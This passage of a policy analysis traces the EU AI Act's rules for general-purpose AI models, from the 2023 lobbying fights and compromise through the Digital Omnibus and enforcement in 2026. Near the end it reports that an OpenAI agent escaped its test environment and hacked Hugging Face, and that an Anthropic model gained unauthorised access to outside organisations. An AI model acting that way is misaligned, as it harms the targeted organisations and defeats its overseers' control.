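Even so, a few per cent is not a serious obstacle for a company that trains models at this scale. The Future Society counted six companies with models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and none was European.

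Compliance would take a larger share of a small developer's budget, because much of the cost is fixed. A hypothetical developer with a total budget of €5 million would spend about 16% of it on compliance if it had to pay the same €824,000. It would probably pay less, with European wages and a simpler model to test, but documentation and quality management alone would cost €360,000, or 7% of the budget. For Mistral, €824,000 was less than 1% of the €105 million it had raised, but Article 28b made no exception for developers with small budgets. The associations' complaint about cost was therefore fairly strong against Article 28b as the Parliament wrote it, but weak against a special tier for the largest models.

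### Did lobbying change the outcome?

Other critics objected to how the governments had reached their position. In Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 66% of the meetings on AI that MEPs held in 2023 were with corporate interests, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022. The share for senior Commission officials was 86%. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 185 of 277 meetings in the Parliament, up to 12 October, and 84 of 97 in the Commission. Of the other 13 Commission meetings, twelve were with civil society and one was with academics or research institutes. The group later put the Commission's share for 2023 at 78%.

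On the day of the December trilogue, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) went further and called the three governments' turnaround "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying". The meeting figures cannot show this, because they cover the Parliament and the Commission, while the turnaround took place in Paris, Berlin and Rome. In the Parliament, 225 of the 277 meetings came before the June vote, in which members adopted Article 28b over the industry's objections. The figures also don't show what officials thought before the meetings. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory itself cited the journalist Luca Bertuzzi's report that the large American companies had lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing the lobbying for them.

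Company documents are better evidence than meeting counts, and Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers that Microsoft and Google had sent to member states during the trilogues. Microsoft asked the states to remove the references to independent experts from the rules for foundation models, and the three governments' non-paper does not require their involvement. Meta sent a 134-page table that copied the negotiators' format, with "Meta's suggestion" in the column for the final compromise. These papers show what the companies wanted and how closely they followed the talks, but the governments may have reached the same view for their own reasons, such as wanting national champions.

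Writing in Verfassungsblog, Bareis focused more on technology companies' ideas than on their meetings. Bareis argued that the companies present themselves as indispensable, warn of losing a race with China and offer ethical principles in place of law, until governments adopt the same language. The non-paper, which refers to a "global race of AI", fits that description. But Bareis counted Mistral and Aleph Alpha among the giants that own the infrastructure for foundation models, and so missed that the two were persuasive because ministers could present them as Europe's answer to those giants.

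Research on EU lobbying in general gives the critics some support. *Does Access Mean Success?* (Logeart 2025) compared the content of lobbying with later changes in EU regulations, using plagiarism detection and GPT-4 to find requests that had succeeded. The study matched organisations that had access to policymakers with similar ones that did not, to separate the effect of meetings from other advantages. Access was associated with a higher chance of success, especially for organisations that had more meetings or met higher-level officials. Evidence from turnover among policymakers suggested that personal connections mattered more than the information lobbyists supplied. This makes the critics' account of Cédric O, the former minister who lobbied for Mistral, more plausible, although the finding is an average over many laws.

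However, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) concluded in *Interest Group Success in the European Union* that business is less successful overall than citizen groups in EU lawmaking, but can protect its interests when there is little conflict between interest groups. There was plenty of conflict over the AI Act. The Loop's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* describes a similar advantage for citizen groups across 56 issues, though only in getting a subject onto the agenda.

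Newer work on AI companies documents their methods better than the effects of those methods. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched news stories for signs of corporate capture, in which public bodies come to serve companies' interests. It found 249 cases in 100 stories published around four AI events between 2023 and 2025, according to Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of 'Big Tobacco and Big Pharma'*. News stories can show that companies used a tactic, but seldom whether a law would have been different without it. Lobbying probably helped to move the three governments in November 2023, but nobody has measured by how much.

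### Stanford's two-tier proposal

On 1 December, Stanford CRFM published a compromise proposal with precise duties. Its five authors, including former Member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, described it as possible common ground rather than their ideal law.

In the lower tier, every commercial provider would register its model in an EU database and publish a transparency report. The report would cover the data sources, the computing power and energy used, and the model's capabilities, limits, test results, permitted uses and foreseeable risks. It would also describe what the provider had done about those risks and explain why any had been left unaddressed.

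The researchers informally estimated the cost of each item. They rated most as "minimal cost", because developers already have the information, and a few, such as describing the data and the risks, as "some cost". They did not count legal staff, and they conceded that naming data sources might need legal review because it could expose a developer to liability. They also challenged developers who complained about costs to say which items were especially onerous, something the trade associations had not done.

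Providers of models with a large impact on society would also have to attack their own models in tests and report the results to the AI Office, a planned EU supervisory body. They would have to give approved outside auditors access to the models, secure the models against theft, check the training data and report harmful incidents.

The lower tier came close to the "transparency standards" that DIGITALEUROPE's group had said it could accept, though it required much more detail than a model card. The group opposed the upper tier. But Stanford's threshold avoided the complaint that nobody can measure a "very capable" model, because it was based on use, such as the number of paying customers or of high-risk products built on the model. To make the counting possible, each seller of a high-risk product would declare which models it relied on, much as scientific papers cite their sources.

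Google's objection to counting users also applies to this test, because a new model with dangerous capabilities and few customers would start in the lower tier, without outside auditors. The researchers did not propose a number for the threshold because providers disclosed too little about how widely people used their models. They wanted the AI Office to set the number and to be able to change it quickly. On that point they were closer to the Council than to the Parliament.

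## The December 2023 compromise and its rules in practice, to December 2026

The negotiators settled on two tiers, as Stanford CRFM had proposed, but separated them by computing power instead of use. Much of the design came from the Commission's compromise text of 19 November, which replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI (GPAI) model" and kept heavier duties for models that posed systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. It also provided for codes of practice to help work out the details. Spain based its later negotiating texts on this plan, which included a form of the codes France, Germany and Italy wanted and kept the Parliament's legally binding rules for companies.

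The trilogue opened on 6 December and lasted about 36 hours, spread over three days. The negotiators agreed on the rules for models during the first night, spent most of the remaining time on police use of AI, and announced a deal late on 8 December. Three days later President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France held out for weeks, seeking lighter transparency duties and better protection for trade secrets, but on 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the text. CCIA Europe (2024) responded that many of the rules remained unclear and that the negotiators had declared "victory" too early.

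### What the Act requires

Under the Act, a GPAI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products. The Commission later added a rule of thumb. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. The provider of any such model must:

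- write technical documentation and show it to the authorities on request;
- tell downstream firms enough about the model's capabilities and limits for them to meet their own duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including authors' opt-outs from text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the documentation or supply the information for downstream providers, unless the model poses systemic risk.

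The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers usually estimate the total with a simple formula:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to process the text and four to work out the adjustments. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold.

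A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, based on criteria such as test results or the number of business users. In either case the provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce its systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against cyberattacks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Parliament had wanted €10 million or 2%.

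*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) sorts the Act's duties by type, by the providers they bind and by who receives the information, and does the same for the Parliament's draft and Stanford's own proposal. It counts 25 requirements for GPAI models in the final law, mostly disclosures to governments or downstream firms. Below the systemic-risk tier, the only duty other than disclosure concerns copyright. The count does not measure the burden, since a single duty to reduce systemic risks may cost more than a dozen disclosures, but it shows how much of Article 28b the negotiators removed for ordinary models.

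| Request of the associations | Article 28b | Adopted Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only transparency duties** (23 November) | Testing, data governance and risk reduction for every model | Disclosure and a copyright policy for most models; safety duties for those with systemic risk | Partly granted |
| **No tier for "very capable" models** (23 November) | One set of duties for all | Second tier above 10^25 FLOP or by designation | Refused |
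| **Criteria that follow risk and scientific consensus** (27 November) | No tiers, so no criteria | Compute by default, other criteria available | Partly granted |
| **Companies divide responsibilities themselves** (23 November) | Fixed duties for the provider | Legal minimum, with written agreements between suppliers and sellers of high-risk systems | Partly granted |
| **Formal mechanism for informing downstream firms** (27 November) | Documentation and instructions | Documentation and information | Granted |
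| **Co-regulation** (27 November) | None | Codes of practice, backed by binding duties | Granted |
| **No new copyright duties** (both) | Summary of copyrighted training material | Copyright policy and a summary of all training content | Refused |

Providers of ordinary models no longer had to involve independent experts, run a quality management system or register in an EU database. This addressed much of the complaint about cost. Evaluation and quality management made up nearly all of the €824,000 that The Future Society had estimated for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and the adopted Act requires neither for models trained with that much compute.

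The public also gets little information under the compromise, although transparency was the one principle that all sides had accepted. Bommasani and colleagues found that the GPAI rules require providers to disclose only one thing to everyone, a summary of training content. Even the three governments had wanted every developer to publish a model card. Customers and authorities can now obtain information that journalists and academics cannot. The researchers also regretted that the Act gave independent auditors no right of access to models and users no channel for reporting harm.

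### The associations' reactions and Mistral's deal with Microsoft

In DIGITALEUROPE's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost* (2023), director general Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl said a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had upended the risk-based approach. But the Parliament had adopted Article 28b six months earlier, and it was the three governments' objections that came at the last minute. Bonefeld-Dahl worried most about small software companies with no experience of product legislation. The federation also repeated its €300,000 compliance figure, again without mentioning that it applied to high-risk products.

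CCIA Europe was harsher. Its head, Daniel Friedlaender, said in *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), "Regrettably speed seems to have prevailed over quality". The association welcomed the chance for developers to show that a system was not high-risk, but thought the "stringent obligations" on cutting-edge models would slow innovation and might drive European companies abroad. "Stringent" accurately describes only the upper tier of obligations. The European AI Forum, which had argued in October against any compute threshold, welcomed the deal.

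On 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after the ambassadors' vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would offer Mistral's new model, Mistral Large, through its cloud service and invest €15 million in the company. Some MEPs felt deceived. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the Act, said the talk of European champions seemed to have been a front for lobbying by American technology companies.

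The partnership alone does not prove that, because Microsoft's investment was small beside what Mistral had already raised, and a start-up that needs computing power and customers has ordinary reasons to work with a cloud company. But governments had defended Mistral as an alternative to the American giants, and the partnership made that harder to believe. When the Act entered into force, within eight months of the December compromise, Bommasani and colleagues listed eight models that the research group Epoch estimated had passed 10^25 FLOP. One was Mistral Large. The upper tier therefore appeared to include the European firm that had fought hardest against regulation, although critics had expected it to fall almost entirely on companies from outside Europe.

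### The code of practice

The GPAI duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. CCIA Europe had asked EU leaders in June to pause the Act, but the Commission kept to the date. In July, the Commission published the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts had drafted. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for the few whose models pose systemic risk. Providers can choose whether to sign, but those that do not must show in another way that they comply with the law.

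*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatures, particularly Mistral's, count against the fear that developers would leave Europe rather than accept duties on their models. They do not show that complying is cheap or that companies comply.

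In the first year of the GPAI rules, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. The three governments had also wanted a period without sanctions, but their plan, unlike the Act, set no end date for it. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

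### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to simplify the Act. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It did not change the GPAI duties in Articles 53 to 55, and the law firm Steptoe confirmed in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) that it did not suspend or defer them. The main change for GPAI providers was that the Commission no longer needs a separate legal act to approve the code of practice. In explaining this change, the legislators noted that such codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A signatory can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission may still find that it has broken the law.

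The Omnibus mostly gave relief to sellers of high-risk systems. They now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, or until 2 August 2028 if the AI is part of a product that other EU safety laws cover. Legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The associations had wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. For at least sixteen months the EU will do nearly the opposite, enforcing its rules for models while its main rules for dangerous uses do not yet apply.

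Some of the other changes address complaints from November 2023 more directly than any exemption for foundation models could have. All small and medium-sized firms may now set up a simplified quality management system, which previously only firms with fewer than ten employees could do. Quality management accounted for most of the €300,000 estimate. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing product laws protect people well enough for parts of the AI Act not to apply. That could help medical device makers, who had called themselves collateral damage, though they do not yet know how much. Machinery makers did better because the legislators moved most of their AI rules into the machinery law.

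The Omnibus also strengthened the position of some downstream firms. If a company turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply adequate documentation, disclose known failures and, where relevant, give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. In September 2023, CCIA Europe and its allies had asked for the freedom to forbid such uses, which the Act allowed from the start.

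### A threshold that catches more and more models

DIGITALEUROPE's group had warned that a test for very capable models would not be future-proof, and the 10^25 threshold has quickly become outdated. The code's safety chapter was written by experts who assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. In a statement published among artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they explained that the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model can exceed the threshold and still be too far behind them to fit the definition.

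There is no official count of models above the threshold, and the unofficial counts conflict. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a consultancy's website, reports that Epoch AI counted 12 models on 20 April 2026 and more than 30 about twelve days later. Developers are unlikely to have released 18 such models in that time, so much of the difference probably comes from how Epoch counted. The upward trend is clearer than the current count. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

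The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law, and must do so under the Act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, who had opposed both governments over self-regulation in 2023, also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a revision, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, though the Commission's website described the threshold as under review.

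Delay causes practical problems because the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the GPAI rules, is small. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. A threshold that also covers dozens of weaker models makes that focus harder to defend, but it does not oblige the office to inspect them all equally.

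### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over GPAI providers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks, impose fines and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. Its staff prefer to start with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice". The AI Office also opened a channel for downstream firms to report their model suppliers, so small firms with little bargaining power don't have to rely only on their contracts.

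The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission was now at least asking about the kind of outside scrutiny that Article 28b would have required.

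More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Many had published only a cursory summary of their training data, or none. The associations had argued that existing copyright law was sufficient, but these gaps suggest that authors would have learned even less without a specific duty to disclose. They also show that the duty alone did not make all companies comply during the year without sanctions.

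In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance called it "an uncomfortable coincidence" that the Hugging Face attack came just before the Commission gained its powers, Soares reports. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and said the EU could even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission had judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting. As of early December 2026, the only formal steps made public were requests for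 information.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents at all, a doubt that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* raised in October 2026. The definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. If a model escapes during a test, its developer can argue that the duties did not yet apply. The Commission can reply that a provider must notify it of a systemic-risk model during development, which would make little sense if the law ignored everything before release. In 2023 the two sides argued about whether risk begins with the model or with its use, and paid little attention to models that cause harm before they have any customers.
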